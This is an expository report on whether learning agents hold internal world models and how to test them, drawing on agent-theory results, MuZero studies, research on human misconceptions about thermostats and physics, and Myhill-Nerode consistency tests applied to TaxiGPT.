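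The bound is much less useful for rare events, much as training can leave errors with a small *f* × *L* uncorrected. If *P* is 0.01, then with *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1 the error can be as large as 0.015, so the agent may act as though the event never happens. Guaranteeing an error below 0.001 would take goals of depth about 22,000.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents trained on 500 to 10,000 random steps. For agents with the most training, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.031 with goals of depth 600. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still worked because the agents did well on average. The experiment shows that an agent's choices can reveal the model it plans with. However,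 all these agents were built to plan with an explicit learned model, so the experiment doesn't show that agents built without one acquire it.

The theorem doesn't show this either, at least in this report's sense of "internal model". Richens and colleagues point out that they prove a model is encoded in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would meet their conditions. An agent may also have an accurate model but plan badly with it. It may then violate the bound, and the procedure may fail to recover what the agent has learned.

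A variant of the theorem is more useful for finding errors. It assumes that the agent chooses almost optimally according to its own model, whether or not that model is true. The procedure then recovers the agent's model, including its mistakes. An agent whose model is the ring from the walker example would bet that a step left from position 1 leads to position 11.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, relaxes several of the original theorem's assumptions, including that the agent always chooses the same action in the same circumstances. His version also covers agents that choose at random. For the case with fifty attempts, *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, his bound on the error is about 0.12 instead of 0.075. The bound applies only if δ is below one half, because an agent that picks between the two goals by tossing a coin always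 achieves at least half the best probability of success, and its choices reveal nothing. For agents that do not choose at random, he also shows that simpler goals are enough, such as a choice between several successes in a row and several failures in a row.

### Short goals and few goals

The theorem implies little about agents that pursue only short goals. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an agent that is optimal for every goal about the next state place no bound on any transition probability. If one action reaches the target with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.8, the agent takes the first, but it would do the same if the probabilities were 0.2 and 0.1. Its choices show only which action is at least as good as the other, and an agent could choose correctly with very inaccurate probabilities.

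Success at longer goals doesn't require an accurate model if the goals never depend on the part that is wrong. Suppose that an illegal step leaves the walker where he is, and that an agent with the ring model has to bring him to a given position. The agent takes the shortest route on its map and never revises the map. If the target is at most five places away, the shortest route on the ring is also correct on the line. If the target is six or more places away, the opposite direction is shorter on the ring, so the agent sends the walker to the end of the line, where he gets stuck. Of the 110 pairs of different starting and target positions, the agent succeeds on 80 and fails on 30. If all its goals came from those 80 pairs, it would always succeed even though its map is wrong.

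The theorem would exclude the ring because it requires success on goals that depend on each transition, including a step left from 1. It does not require success on every possible goal, since the proof uses only a small set of goals about each transition.

Some errors in an agent's model don't prevent it from achieving every goal. Richens and colleagues note that if two variables change at the same time, an agent can plan perfectly without knowing which one causes the other. The direction of causation matters only when someone changes the environment, as in the doctor's case.

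Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that cannot see the full state, but his goals still refer to the true states. This matters because if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, the best action would not depend on the transition probabilities. His proof also lets the agent wander at random for any length of time, and he notes that the result may fail if the agent is penalised for taking time.

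### False models that give the right plan

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, approach accuracy from the opposite direction. They argue that a system with limited capacity should learn only what its planning requires. A planner compares policies, which are rules for choosing actions, by estimating the reward each will earn. A value function *v* gives each state a number, usually the total reward expected from there on. To update the value of a state *s* under a policy π, the planner uses the Bellman operator

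*T*<sub>π</sub>*v*(*s*) = average of [*r* + γ*v*(*s'*)],

where *r* is the immediate reward, *s'* is the next state and γ is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. The average covers the actions π may choose and the states they may lead to.

Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same result for every policy and value function in those sets. They can differ on where actions lead, as long as the averages match.

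For example, suppose a courier can take a ferry or a train. The ferry lands at the north pier half the time and the south pier the other half, but in the courier's model, it always lands at the south pier. If the customer will collect the parcel from either pier, each landing is worth 10. The train is worth 8, whatever the customer wants.

| Delivery | True value of ferry | Value of ferry in the model | Value of train | Choice with the model | Best choice |
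|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either pier | 10 | 10 | 8 | Ferry | Ferry |
| South pier only | 5 | 10 | 8 | Ferry | Train |

For the first delivery, the false model is value equivalent to the true one and gives the best plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) makes the common point that models need not capture every aspect of an environment. This example goes further, because the courier's model is wrong about which pier the ferry reaches, whereas a coarse model would leave the pier unspecified. Choosing well requires even less than value equivalence, since a model that wrongly valued the ferry at 9 would still give the right plan.

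The second delivery exposes the error. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that as the set of policies and value functions grows, fewer models remain equivalent to the true one, until only the true model is left. In a world like the walker's, with eleven positions and two actions, a model has 220 transition probabilities that can vary freely. If the policies cover both actions everywhere, five independent value functions can leave up to 132 degrees of freedom, while eleven leave none. Adding a value function that is a weighted sum of earlier ones rules out no further models.

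Greater accuracy can even be a disadvantage. When a system can represent only some models, the one that predicts transitions best may not be value equivalent to the true model, even if another one it can represent is. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a follow-up paper, similarly criticises methods that ignore how a model will be used, because they may spend effort on irrelevant aspects of the environment.

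### What MuZero's model gets wrong

MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, is the best-known system of this kind. It matched the superhuman play of its predecessor AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi, and it also plays Atari video games. MuZero looks ahead with a learned model, whereas AlphaZero used the game's actual rules. Training compares the model's predictions of rewards, values and good moves with targets, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the transitions have no explicit target.

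In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested whether MuZero's learned model at least predicts rewards correctly. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. For a given policy, they compared the total reward over a limited number of steps in the real environment with the total the model predicted for the same actions.

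MuZero's learned model was generally not accurate enough to evaluate policies, and it became less accurate as the policies differed more from the one that had collected its training data. This limits how far MuZero can improve by planning, because the model's predictions may be wrong for a better policy that is very different from the current one. The search partly avoids this problem because a separate learned component, the policy prior, guides it towards moves for which the model is more accurate.

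He and colleagues also found that agents performed much better with search than when they took the policy prior's moves directly, but the learned value function may account for some of this gain. Agents could therefore perform well with a model that had substantial errors. The three tasks are much simpler than Go, though, so the errors may be larger or smaller in the models behind MuZero's most impressive results.

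An earlier experiment suggests that greater accuracy would have changed little. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reports that additional training to predict observations made MuZero's model slightly more accurate but did not qualitatively change MuZero's behaviour. Because the improvement was small, this is weak evidence about how a fully accurate model would affect behaviour.

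### Working out what success has tested

The courier's choices show how the two arguments fit together. Let *p* be the probability that the ferry lands at the south pier. If the customer accepts delivery only at that pier, the ferry is worth 10*p*. When a courier who always makes the best choice takes a train worth 8, we learn only that *p* is at most 0.8. If he then takes the ferry when the train is worth 4, *p* must be at least 0.4. Many such choices, with different values for the train, would locate *p* precisely. Richens and colleagues' procedure works in the same way, with *k* in place of the value of the train. If the customer accepts either pier, the ferry is worth 10 whatever *p* is, so the courier's choices reveal nothing about *p*, however many he makes.

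In practice, success requires a model to be accurate only about the features of the domain on which the tested goals depend, and only as accurate as the choices between options require. A good record is evidence against a suspected error only if the tested goals included distinguishing cases for it. In the ring example, a thousand successful trips of up to five places would provide no evidence against the suspected error, but a single successful trip from position 1 to position 11 would provide strong evidence.

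The number of tasks a system has been tested on is a poor measure of how much of its model has been tested, because many tasks may depend on the same few features. A more informative check is to list the features that at least one tested goal depends on, and compare them with the features that future users' requests may depend on. A route planner that has only had to find the fastest route may have a false model of which roads are steep, and this will matter when a cyclist asks for a flat route.

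## Human misconceptions that are good enough to act on

People also act for years on false models of everyday things. In several well-studied cases, engineers or physicists know exactly how the thing works, so researchers can say where the belief is false and which actions it should cause to go wrong. These studies suggest where a neural network's errors may lie and how to test for them, though they do not show what happens inside the network.

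### The thermostat as a tap

A typical home thermostat is a switch that turns the furnace on when the room is colder than the setting and off when the room is warm enough. The furnace runs at a single rate. Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, calls this account the feedback theory. Many people instead believe what he calls the valve theory, that a thermostat works like a tap and a higher setting makes the furnace produce more heat per minute.

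Kempton interviewed 30 Michigan households about energy use in general, then held eight interviews focused on heating with 12 people. Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties, was the clearest believer in the valve theory. He compared the thermostat to a gas pedal, an electric mixer and a water tap, and said that a light switch was different. When he was cold, he might turn the dial up high to get heat quickly. To keep the house at an even temperature, he looked for a setting where heat came in as fast as it was lost. His descriptions, comparisons and habits fit together, which suggests he had a single model rather than separate rules.

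Of the 12 people, two held the full valve theory and at least three held part of it. Kempton also drew on two other studies. In Wales, researchers interviewed the residents of 38 new houses, and 62 per cent said that a cold house would warm up faster with the thermostat turned fully up. In Massachusetts, 24 to 46 per cent of 43 students would have set the dial above the temperature they wanted, depending on which questions came first. From these small samples, Kempton estimated that 25 to 50 per cent of Americans use at least part of the valve theory.

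The theory is false, but much of the advice that follows from it is good.

| Situation | What a believer in the valve theory does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Going to bed | Turns the dial down to save fuel | Saves fuel, though for a different reason: a cooler house loses less heat |
| Colder weather | Turns the dial up | Often helps, because draughts and uneven heating leave some rooms cold |
| Coming home to a cold house | Turns the dial well up for a while | The air reaches the desired temperature no sooner, but the extra warmth makes up for cold walls and clothes |
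| An ordinary day at home | Keeps adjusting the dial | Wastes effort, and wastes fuel if he forgets to turn it down again |

People with the correct feedback theory can do worse than people with the wrong theory. One woman told Kempton that her husband saw no point in lowering the thermostat at night, because the furnace would have to reheat the whole house the next morning. He understood that the thermostat works as a switch but ignored the heat that escapes through the walls. The heat needed to rewarm the furniture equals the heat the furnace did not have to supply while the furniture cooled, so the two cancel out. Lowering the thermostat still saves fuel because a cooler house loses less heat. When it is 35°F outside, a house at 55°F loses a third less heat per hour than a house at 65°F. Kempton thought that converting everyone to the feedback theory might use more fuel than it saved,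 if it led people to stop turning the heating down at night.

A householder seldom discovers that the valve theory is wrong, because most of what he notices fits both theories. If he turns the dial up in a cold house, the house gets warm, and if he turns it down at night, he uses less fuel. He could tell the theories apart by timing how long the air takes to reach 65°F with the dial at 65 and then, on an equally cold day, with the dial at 85. The times would be the same, whereas if the dial were a valve, the air would warm faster at 85. He could also leave the dial alone while the weather changed and see whether the room stayed at the same temperature. But if he believes the valve theory, he has no reason to try either test, and if he adjusts the dial every hour, he never sees what the thermostat does by itself.

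People may keep a wrong model even after seeing a case that distinguishes it from the right one. Bill had heard the furnace at his parents' house switch itself on and off during the night, and explained this by supposing that some thermostats were more sophisticated than others. Seven months after the interview, he told Kempton that he had probably gone back to using his own thermostat as before.

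It is hard to tell from behaviour alone which theory a person holds. Kempton examined automatic records of thermostat settings from two New Jersey houses. In one, the residents changed the setting mostly around waking, midday and evening. In the other, somebody changed it at least hourly whenever anyone was awake, and over two years the settings ranged from 61 to 85°F. Kempton attributed the constant changes to the valve theory, but he had not interviewed the residents, and he acknowledged that a family quarrel about the temperature could produce the same record. Bill did hold the valve theory, but he considered it wanton to turn the heating up high, so he sometimes put up with the cold and used the dial as a believer in the feedback theory would.

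Later studies have also had difficulty establishing which theory people hold. Revell and Stanton (2014), in *Case studies of mental models in home heat control*, found distinct and inaccurate models of heating systems among people in the UK. They could identify the feedback theory in what people thought about thermostats, but could not unambiguously classify other accounts under the valve theory or its rivals. Aragon, James and Gauthier (2022), in *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial*, analysed radiator settings in 47 care-home flats over 12 months. In their grouping, 24.5 per cent of households hardly touched the controls, 26.5 per cent adjusted them often by some strategy of their own, and 49 per cent changed the setting when the outdoor temperature changed. Aragon and colleagues considered this last habit comparable to having a feedback model. But Kempton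 had derived the same habit from the valve theory, since someone who held the feedback theory would expect the thermostat to deal with the weather. The trial therefore shows how differently people use heating controls, but is weak evidence about what they believe.

One way to look for such an error in a learned system is to sort test questions by whether ordinary experience would distinguish the suspected wrong model from the right one. Suppose engineers train a heating controller on household records. Asking it how long the room will take to reach 65°F at two different settings tests for a valve model, but asking whether a lower setting saves fuel at night does not, because the answer is yes under either model. A controller with a valve model should answer the fuel question correctly but predict faster warming at the higher setting. If the controller's errors about warming times go in no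 particular direction, it more likely has no model of the thermostat than a false one.

### Judging wrongly and acting correctly

Many people believe that heavy objects fall faster than light ones. In a vacuum all objects fall at the same rate, and in air the heavier one is usually only slightly ahead. *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience* (Vicovaro, 2023) reviews experiments in which people showed this belief both on paper and when predicting how real objects they could handle would fall. In one, people watched life-size simulations of spheres falling about two metres. They accepted impossibly high speeds as natural for wooden spheres and impossibly low speeds for polystyrene ones.

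The belief that heavier objects fall faster seems to disappear when people have to catch a ball. Vicovaro describes an experiment in which participants caught falling spheres at the right moment, whatever the spheres' mass. They could hardly have done so if they had relied on the belief. A ball takes 0.64 seconds to fall two metres, and someone who expected a heavy ball to take a fifth less time would close their hand while the ball was still 72 centimetres above it.

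Some researchers therefore propose that people have an accurate representation of physical laws that guides movement but is unavailable for other tasks. A pendulum experiment supports this idea. Participants made large errors when they drew the path of the weight after the cord was cut, but their answers largely agreed with physics when they placed a bucket to catch it. Comparing individuals' answers suggested that they relied on different knowledge in the two tasks.

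In other cases, people's actions show the same error as their judgements. In tests on paper, about half of participants expected a ball released by a moving carrier to fall straight down. A ball dropped from one metre by someone walking at 1.5 metres per second actually lands about 68 centimetres further on. When researchers asked people to drop a ball onto a target on the floor while walking, about half let go directly above the target and missed. Vicovaro also cites experiments on throwing with a slingshot that found no difference between judgement and action. We therefore can't assume that people who judge a motion wrongly will still act correctly without testing it.

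The size-weight illusion has long seemed a clear example of people lifting objects with the right force while misjudging their weight. If a large and a small object weigh the same, the small one feels heavier. One explanation, the sensorimotor mismatch theory, is that people expect the large object to be heavier and lift it with too much force, so it rises more easily than they expected and feels light. Harris, Saccone and colleagues (2024), in *New evidence for the sensorimotor mismatch theory of weight perception*, recount how an experiment by Flanagan and Beltzner in 2000 turned opinion against this explanation. Over 40 lifts, people learned to apply force at the same rate to both objects, but the illusion remained just as strong.

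Buckingham and Goodale (2010), in *Lifting without Seeing*, obtained the same result with 19 students who lifted three cubes of different sizes, each weighing 700 grams. The students soon corrected their force, but the small cube still felt heavier. Another 20 students saw one of the cubes for a second before their goggles closed, then lifted a cube without seeing it. Unknown to them, it was always the medium-sized one. It felt lighter when they had just seen the large cube. They also used more force after seeing the large cube and did not correct this over 45 lifts. The motor system seems to need more than the feel of the lift to correct itself, although the five-second wait between seeing and lifting may also have contributed.

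The same researchers later gave 28 participants small and large cubes that looked like solid metal or polystyrene but all weighed 700 grams (Buckingham and Goodale, 2013, *Size Matters*). They found three different patterns in the same people.

| What the experiment measured | Metal cubes | Polystyrene cubes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected difference between large and small, before lifting | 32% | 16% |
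| Size-weight illusion | Strong | Equally strong |
| Force at the start of the lift | More for the large cube throughout | About the same for both sizes |

The participants knew that size matters more for the weight of metal, but this did not affect how strongly they felt the illusion. The difference in force between the materials was only marginally significant, and two other measures of force did not show it. Even so, anyone who had measured only one of the three outputs would have misjudged the other two.

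Harris and colleagues doubt that force and felt weight are independent. They had 34 people lift two 300-gram cubes, with sides of 5 and 8 centimetres. Throughout the experiment, participants used more force on the large cube, by 17.2 per cent on average, and it felt lighter to them. In another experiment, the cubes looked identical but weighed 127 and 518 grams. Participants used 6.4 per cent more force on the light cube just after lifting the heavy one than just after lifting the light one, and it felt lighter. When the heavy cube followed the light one, they used 5.7 per cent less force and it felt heavier. The results of both experiments fit the mismatch theory.

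The study by Harris and colleagues does not settle whether force and felt weight depend on separate representations. When the cubes differed in size, people who used more force tended to report less weight, but this correlation combined lifts of both cubes, so it would also appear if size affected force and felt weight separately. When the cubes looked alike, the researchers could calculate the correlation for each cube, and they found only weak evidence of it for the light cube and none for the heavy one. They suggest that forces did not adapt in their study because participants could not watch the experimenter handling the cubes between lifts. But in Buckingham and Goodale's 2010 experiment, the goggles also stayed closed while the experimenter set out each cube, and forces still adapted in participants who could see their lifts. It remains unclear when forces adapt, so the illusion is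 less secure evidence of separate representations than it appeared in 2000.

A wrong answer in one kind of output does not show that a system goes wrong in another. A robot controlled by a language model might say that a steel ball falls faster than a wooden one and still catch both. A tester can vary something that would matter only if the false belief were true, here the ball's mass, and measure its effect on each output separately. If mass changes the robot's answers but not the timing of its catches, the false belief does not guide the catching. If mass changes both, both may rely on one wrong model or on separate models that are wrong in the same way. Changing the belief inside the system and seeing whether both outputs change would help to tell which.

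### What instruction leaves behind

Teaching can correct people's answers without removing the misconception behind their earlier mistakes. Young children often equate life with movement, so they classify the sun as alive and trees as not alive. *How Children's Cognitive Reflection Shapes Their Science Understanding* (Young and Shtulman, 2020) describes how university students tend to make the same mistakes when they have to answer quickly. In other experiments, adults were slower and less accurate at judging statements such as "dust has weight" than statements such as "bricks have weight". Short tutorials closed the gap in accuracy but not in speed.

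Young and Shtulman had 142 children aged 5 to 12 judge statements about life and matter, take a seven-minute tutorial on one of the two subjects, and then judge new statements. Overall, the children's accuracy was 18.5 per cent higher on statements that agreed with intuition than on those that conflicted with it. After the tutorial, accuracy on the conflicting statements rose by 9.4 per cent in the subject they had studied and did not improve in the other. Children who were better at brain-teasers with tempting wrong answers gained more, perhaps because they were better at setting aside their first thought.

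The effect persists even after long training. Allaire-Duquette, Brault Foisy and colleagues (2021), in *An fMRI study of scientists with a Ph.D. in physics*, asked 25 physicists to judge 128 short statements as scientifically correct or incorrect. The statements came in pairs on the same concept, and a common naive idea led to the right answer for one and the wrong answer for the other.

| Subject | Accuracy when the naive idea is right | Accuracy when the naive idea is wrong | Extra time when the naive idea is wrong |
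|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 96.3% | 80.6% | 0.64 seconds |
| Biology | 89.6% | 76.4% | 0.27 seconds |

The physicists also had more activity in certain frontal brain areas when the naive idea was wrong. Other studies have linked some of these areas to suppressing an automatic response, so Allaire-Duquette and colleagues suggest that the physicists still had the naive ideas and had to hold them back. They call this a hypothesis because the same areas are active in many kinds of mental work, so activity there does not show which kind is happening.

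Slow answers are not decisive evidence either. The physicists may have been slower on some statements because they had less practice with the scientific idea, even if nothing remained of the naive one. The *kind* of mistake is more informative. Students under time pressure mistake moving things for living ones and still things for lifeless ones, as they did as young children. If they were only less certain about biology, their errors should be spread over all sorts of objects. Young and Shtulman mention that patients with Alzheimer's disease make the same mistakes even with plenty of time, and that they explicitly define life as movement. This suggests that they had kept the old idea all along.

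Correcting a learned system may similarly suppress a wrong model without removing it. A tester can check by repeating the test under conditions that make the correction harder to apply. A language model, for example, might have to answer immediately, without writing out intermediate steps, or find the question in a long, distracting text. Harder conditions make any system less accurate, so the tester also needs control questions on which the wrong and corrected models agree. Suppose that after the correction the system answers 95 per cent of both the control questions and the questions about the old error correctly. If harder conditions reduce its accuracy to 90 per cent on the controls and 60 per cent on the others, and most of the new mistakes are ones the wrong model would produce, the system probably still has the wrong model.

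### Evidence that people avoid

People can keep a false belief by avoiding what would disprove it, as in a self-confirming equilibrium. Rich and Gureckis (2018) use the term "learning trap" for a stable false belief that grows out of the learner's own choices. People make such traps harder to escape by generalising from one bad experience to a whole group of options.

Imagine a forager who finds four equally common kinds of mushroom, with red or brown caps and ringed or plain stems. Only red mushrooms with a ring are harmful. The forager eats one, falls ill and concludes that all red mushrooms are harmful. From then on he eats only brown ones, which never make him ill, just as he expects. He misses a third of the edible mushrooms, and nothing he eats gives him reason to change his mind.

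Occasional exploration would correct a simple mistake about a single option, but it may not be enough here. Suppose a meal is worth 1 and an illness is worth −10, and the forager now and then eats a red mushroom without noticing the stem. Half of these mushrooms make him ill, so they are worth −4.5 on average and he is right to go on avoiding them. He no longer believes anything false, since he now knows that some red mushrooms are safe. But his model is coarse, and he still misses a third of the edible mushrooms. He will do better only if he also starts to look at the stems, which he has no reason to do as long as he thinks that only colour matters.

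A developer can test for such a trap by training two copies of a system on the same choices. One copy learns only the results of the options it picks, while the other also learns what would have happened with the options it rejected. If the two copies disagree about the rejected options, the first copy is missing evidence because of its own choices. If they agree and are both wrong, missing feedback is not the whole explanation, and the system may be ignoring a feature it needs.

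### Artefacts, and skills that need no model

Many psychologists now doubt that people's errors about physics reveal false theories. They think people have roughly correct knowledge of physical laws and use it to run a mental simulation, much as a video game computes how objects move. They attribute errors to uncertain perception, or to abstract puzzles unlike anything people do in life. There is good evidence for this. Vicovaro reports that people predict the path of water leaving a curved hose better than the path of a ball leaving a curved tube, although the physics is the same. People are also better at predicting how the liquid in a glass will tilt if they imagine tilting the glass themselves.

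Neupärtl, Tatai and Rothkopf (2020), in *Intuitive physical reasoning about objects' masses transfers to a visuomotor decision task*, tested the idea with a game in which players slid a puck towards a target on a screen. The longer a player held down a button, the faster the puck set off. Friction slows a sliding puck at a constant rate μ*g*, so to travel a distance *d* it needs a starting speed of √(2μ*gd*). A constant force *F* gives a puck of mass *m* that speed after a time

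*T* = *m*√(2μ*gd*)/*F*.

A press must be twice as long for a puck that is twice as heavy, but only about 1.4 times as long for a target that is twice as far away. Neupärtl and colleagues found that this relationship described the presses of 16 players better than a rule in which the press grows in proportion to distance. After watching 24 collisions that showed how heavy an unfamiliar puck was, players adjusted their presses to its mass, even though they could not see where their own shots went.

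People still make some errors in realistic tasks. They expect heavy objects to fall faster even when holding them, and some mistakes about mirrors are larger in front of a real mirror than on paper. Vicovaro also describes an experiment in which people followed Newtonian physics when they propelled real pucks in virtual reality, but used a simpler rule when they pressed keys in front of a monitor. The form of the task cannot be the whole explanation, because Neupärtl and colleagues' players also used a button and a monitor, yet followed Newtonian physics.

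Knots are hard to reconcile with the view that realism is what matters. Croom and Firestone (2024), in *Tangled Physics*, asked people which of two simple knots would be harder to pull apart. The knots differed greatly in strength, and the strongest, the reef knot, forms part of an ordinary shoelace bow. People misjudged the knots' strength in photographs, computer images and videos, and even with diagrams of how the strands crossed. In a further experiment, people could identify the structural differences between the knots but still misjudged their strength. They often ranked the knots in a consistently wrong order, which rules out pure guessing but not a rule of thumb based on how a knot looks.

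Much of this research leaves it uncertain whether people have one wrong model or a set of separate heuristics. Some psychologists think that people have a theory of motion, similar to one from the Middle Ages, in which a push gives an object an impetus that gradually runs out. Others think that people have many small, loosely connected pieces of knowledge, and that which piece they use depends on the situation. On the second view, a person who makes several errors about motion has heuristics rather than one wrong model. Kempton took Bill's consistency as evidence of a connected theory, but he accepted that the word "theory" might suggest more coherence than people's ideas have.

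Successful action does not prove that there is a model either. Vicovaro notes that some researchers question whether people need an internal representation of gravity to intercept a moving object. A fielder who has to catch a high ball shows why. Suppose the ball travels horizontally at speed *u* and stays in the air for a time *T*. Ignoring air resistance, and measuring from eye level, its height at time *t* is ½*gt*(*T* − *t*), and its horizontal distance from the landing point is *u*(*T* − *t*). If the fielder is standing at the landing point, the angle α at which he sees the ball satisfies

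tan α = ½*gt*(*T* − *t*) / [*u*(*T* − *t*)] = *gt*/(2*u*).

If a fielder is standing where the ball will land, the tangent of the ball's angle of elevation from his eye increases at a constant rate. If the rate falls, the ball will land in front of him and he should run forward; if it rises, the ball will go over his head and he should run back. He can follow this rule without knowing anything about gravity or predicting where the ball will land. To find out whether he also has a model of its flight, one could hide the ball halfway through. He could no longer use the rule, but with a model he could still work out where to go. One can test a learned system that reacts to a constant stream of observations in the same way, by interrupting the stream and checking whether the system can still act correctly.

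### Limits of the comparison with people

Most evidence about human misconceptions comes from asking people, and the questions can change the answers. The share of students who said they would overset the thermostat nearly doubled when the preceding questions changed. Bill told Kempton that he had no feedback theory until the interview forced one on him, and that he later forgot it. He also called himself ignorant about thermostats while explaining in detail how he thought they worked. With a neural network, researchers can avoid some of these problems by restoring a saved copy after every question, so that no question affects the next, and by examining and changing the network's internal activity. But a language model's explanation of its own reasoning may be no more reliable than Bill's.

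Some measurements used in studies of people have no direct equivalent in language models. Psychologists treat a slow answer as a sign of conflict between ideas, but a standard transformer uses the same number of layers for every token, however hard the question. A reasoning model may write more before it answers a hard question, but word count is a different measurement from response time, and researchers would have to show that a higher count indicates conflict.

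Brains and networks learn differently. A network has an explicit training loss, usually sees far more examples than a person could, and in many cases stops learning once it is in use. People have no single loss, keep learning while they act, and have pushed and carried things since childhood. Vicovaro suggests that this experience is one source of the belief that heavy objects fall faster, because a heavy ball presses harder on the hand that holds it. A language model that gives the same wrong answer has no such experience and may have learned the answer from text written by people.

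## Testing whether outputs fit one consistent model

When testers know a domain's rules exactly and can question the system as often as they like, a good first test is whether its answers fit a single consistent model of the domain. The test needs only the system's outputs, so it works without access to the system's internal activity.

### States and what separates them

The tester first writes the rules as a *deterministic finite automaton*. It has a finite set of states, including a start state; a finite set of tokens; and a transition function δ that gives exactly one next state for each state and token. Some states are accepting, and a sequence is legal if it leads from the start state to one of them. Vafa and colleagues use a simple version in which every state is accepting except one "reject" state. Every illegal token leads to that state, and no token leads out of it.

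For example, suppose the walker's line has five positions and he starts at 3. The states are 1 to 5 and "reject", and the tokens are L and R. A left step from 3 leads to 2, so δ(3, L) = 2. A left step from 1 would take him off the line, so δ(1, L) = "reject".

Two histories are *equivalent* if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. The Myhill–Nerode theorem states that the smallest automaton has one state for each group of equivalent histories. LLR and RLL both take the walker to position 2, so they are equivalent. L takes him to position 2 and LR takes him to position 3. A single step left or right is legal from both positions, but two steps left are legal only from 3, so L and LR are not equivalent.

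Looking one step ahead therefore cannot distinguish 2 from 3. Vafa and colleagues prove that a system that correctly identifies the legal next tokens after *every* history also correctly identifies all longer legal continuations. But the random generator in the Connect-4 variant shows that a system can be nearly perfect at single steps with no information about the state, so their test compares longer continuations.

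The *Myhill–Nerode boundary* of an ordered pair of states is the set of continuations that are legal from the first state but become illegal from the second, only at the last step. For positions 3 and 2, it contains LL, LRLL, RLLL and longer continuations in which the walker goes back and forth before heading left.

### Compression and distinction

A system's answers also imply a boundary between two histories *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub>. It contains the continuations that the system accepts after *s*<sub>1</sub> but rejects at the last step after *s*<sub>2</sub>. Let *q*<sub>1</sub> and *q*<sub>2</sub> be the states that the two histories really lead to. *W*(*q*) is the set of continuations that are legal from state *q*, and *M*(*s*) is the set that the system accepts after history *s*. If *B<sub>W</sub>* is the true boundary and *B<sub>M</sub>* the system's, then

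boundary recall = |*B<sub>W</sub>* ∩ (*M*(*s*<sub>1</sub>) \ *M*(*s*<sub>2</sub>))| / |*B<sub>W</sub>*|

boundary precision = |*B<sub>M</sub>* ∩ (*W*(*q*<sub>1</sub>) \ *W*(*q*<sub>2</sub>))| / |*B<sub>M</sub>*|.

The bars denote the number of members in a set, ∩ denotes the members two sets have in common, and \ denotes the members of the first set that are not in the second. Recall is the fraction of real differences that appear in the system's answers, and precision is the fraction of differences in its answers that are real.

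*Sequence distinction* applies both measures to histories that lead to different states. *Sequence compression* applies precision to two histories that lead to the same state. Since there is no real difference between the two, a pair scores 0 if the system's answers differ at all and, by convention, 1 if they do not.

Two faulty predictors on the five-position line show how the scores work. One represents the line as a ring, with a false link between 1 and 5, so it accepts every step. The other follows a two-step rule that makes left illegal only immediately after two lefts, and right illegal only immediately after two rights. This rule gives the correct answer after every walk of up to two steps, but after RLL, when the walker is at 2, it wrongly rejects left.

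| Score, for continuations of up to four steps | Histories compared | Ring | Two-step rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | LLR and RLL, both at 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Distinction recall | LR, at 3, and L, at 2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Distinction precision | LR, at 3, and L, at 2 | No boundary to score | 1 |

The two-step rule fails the compression test because it accepts L after LLR but not after RLL. In the distinction test, it correctly accepts LL after LR and rejects it after L. It misses the other two members of the true boundary, LRLL and RLLL, because it accepts LRLL after both histories and rejects RLLL after both.

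The ring passes compression because it gives the same answers after every history. A system with a wrong model can be perfectly consistent, so compression alone won't reveal the error. Distinction does, because it compares the system's answers with the true rules.

Continuations also have to be long enough to reveal an inconsistency. LLR and LRL both lead to position 2, and the two-step rule accepts both next steps after either of them. The inconsistency appears only with "left, left", which the rule accepts after LLR and rejects after LRL.

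### Running the test on TaxiGPT

Vafa and colleagues applied the test to TaxiGPT. Their map of Manhattan has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, each labelled with one of eight compass directions. A training sequence gives the origin and destination, then the turns, then a token for the end of the ride. Each state consists of the current intersection and the destination, so there are about 21 million states.

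The routes came in three kinds. *Shortest paths* connect the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. *Noisy shortest paths* connect the same points after the length of each street is randomly changed to imitate traffic. *Random walks* start at a random intersection and take random legal turns.

To test compression, the tester picks a state at random and walks backwards from it along two random routes of equal length, which gives two histories that end at the same intersection with the same destination. Because a trained network gives almost every token some probability, Vafa and colleagues count a turn as accepted only if its probability is above a threshold ε, usually 0.01. They generate 30 complete continuations after one history, using only accepted turns. The pair fails if the network rejects any of those turns after the other history.

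The distinction test samples 1,000 pairs of different states and a history for each state. It approximates the true boundary by listing the legal five-turn continuations, and the network's boundary by generating 30 continuations.

| Training routes | Number of routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | Nearly 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
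| Noisy shortest paths | 31 million | Nearly 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 91 million | Nearly 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The networks also did their ordinary task well. The one trained on shortest paths produced the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new origins and destinations. Anyone who checked only legal turns and route quality would have missed the low compression scores. Those scores also depended on the length of the continuations. The random-walks network scored 100 per cent on compression when Vafa and colleagues compared single turns, but 50 per cent when they compared full continuations.

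The compression test is very strict, so a score of 0.50 does not mean that the network is wrong about half of Manhattan. If a continuation has about 50 turns, each pair requires about 1,500 comparisons. A network whose answers disagreed independently on one turn in 2,200 would fail about half of its pairs.

The distinction test, by contrast, barely penalises some errors. Fewer than one in a thousand randomly chosen pairs of intersections are neighbours, so a network that often confused neighbouring intersections could still score close to 1. A tester who suspects a particular confusion should sample pairs that would reveal it.

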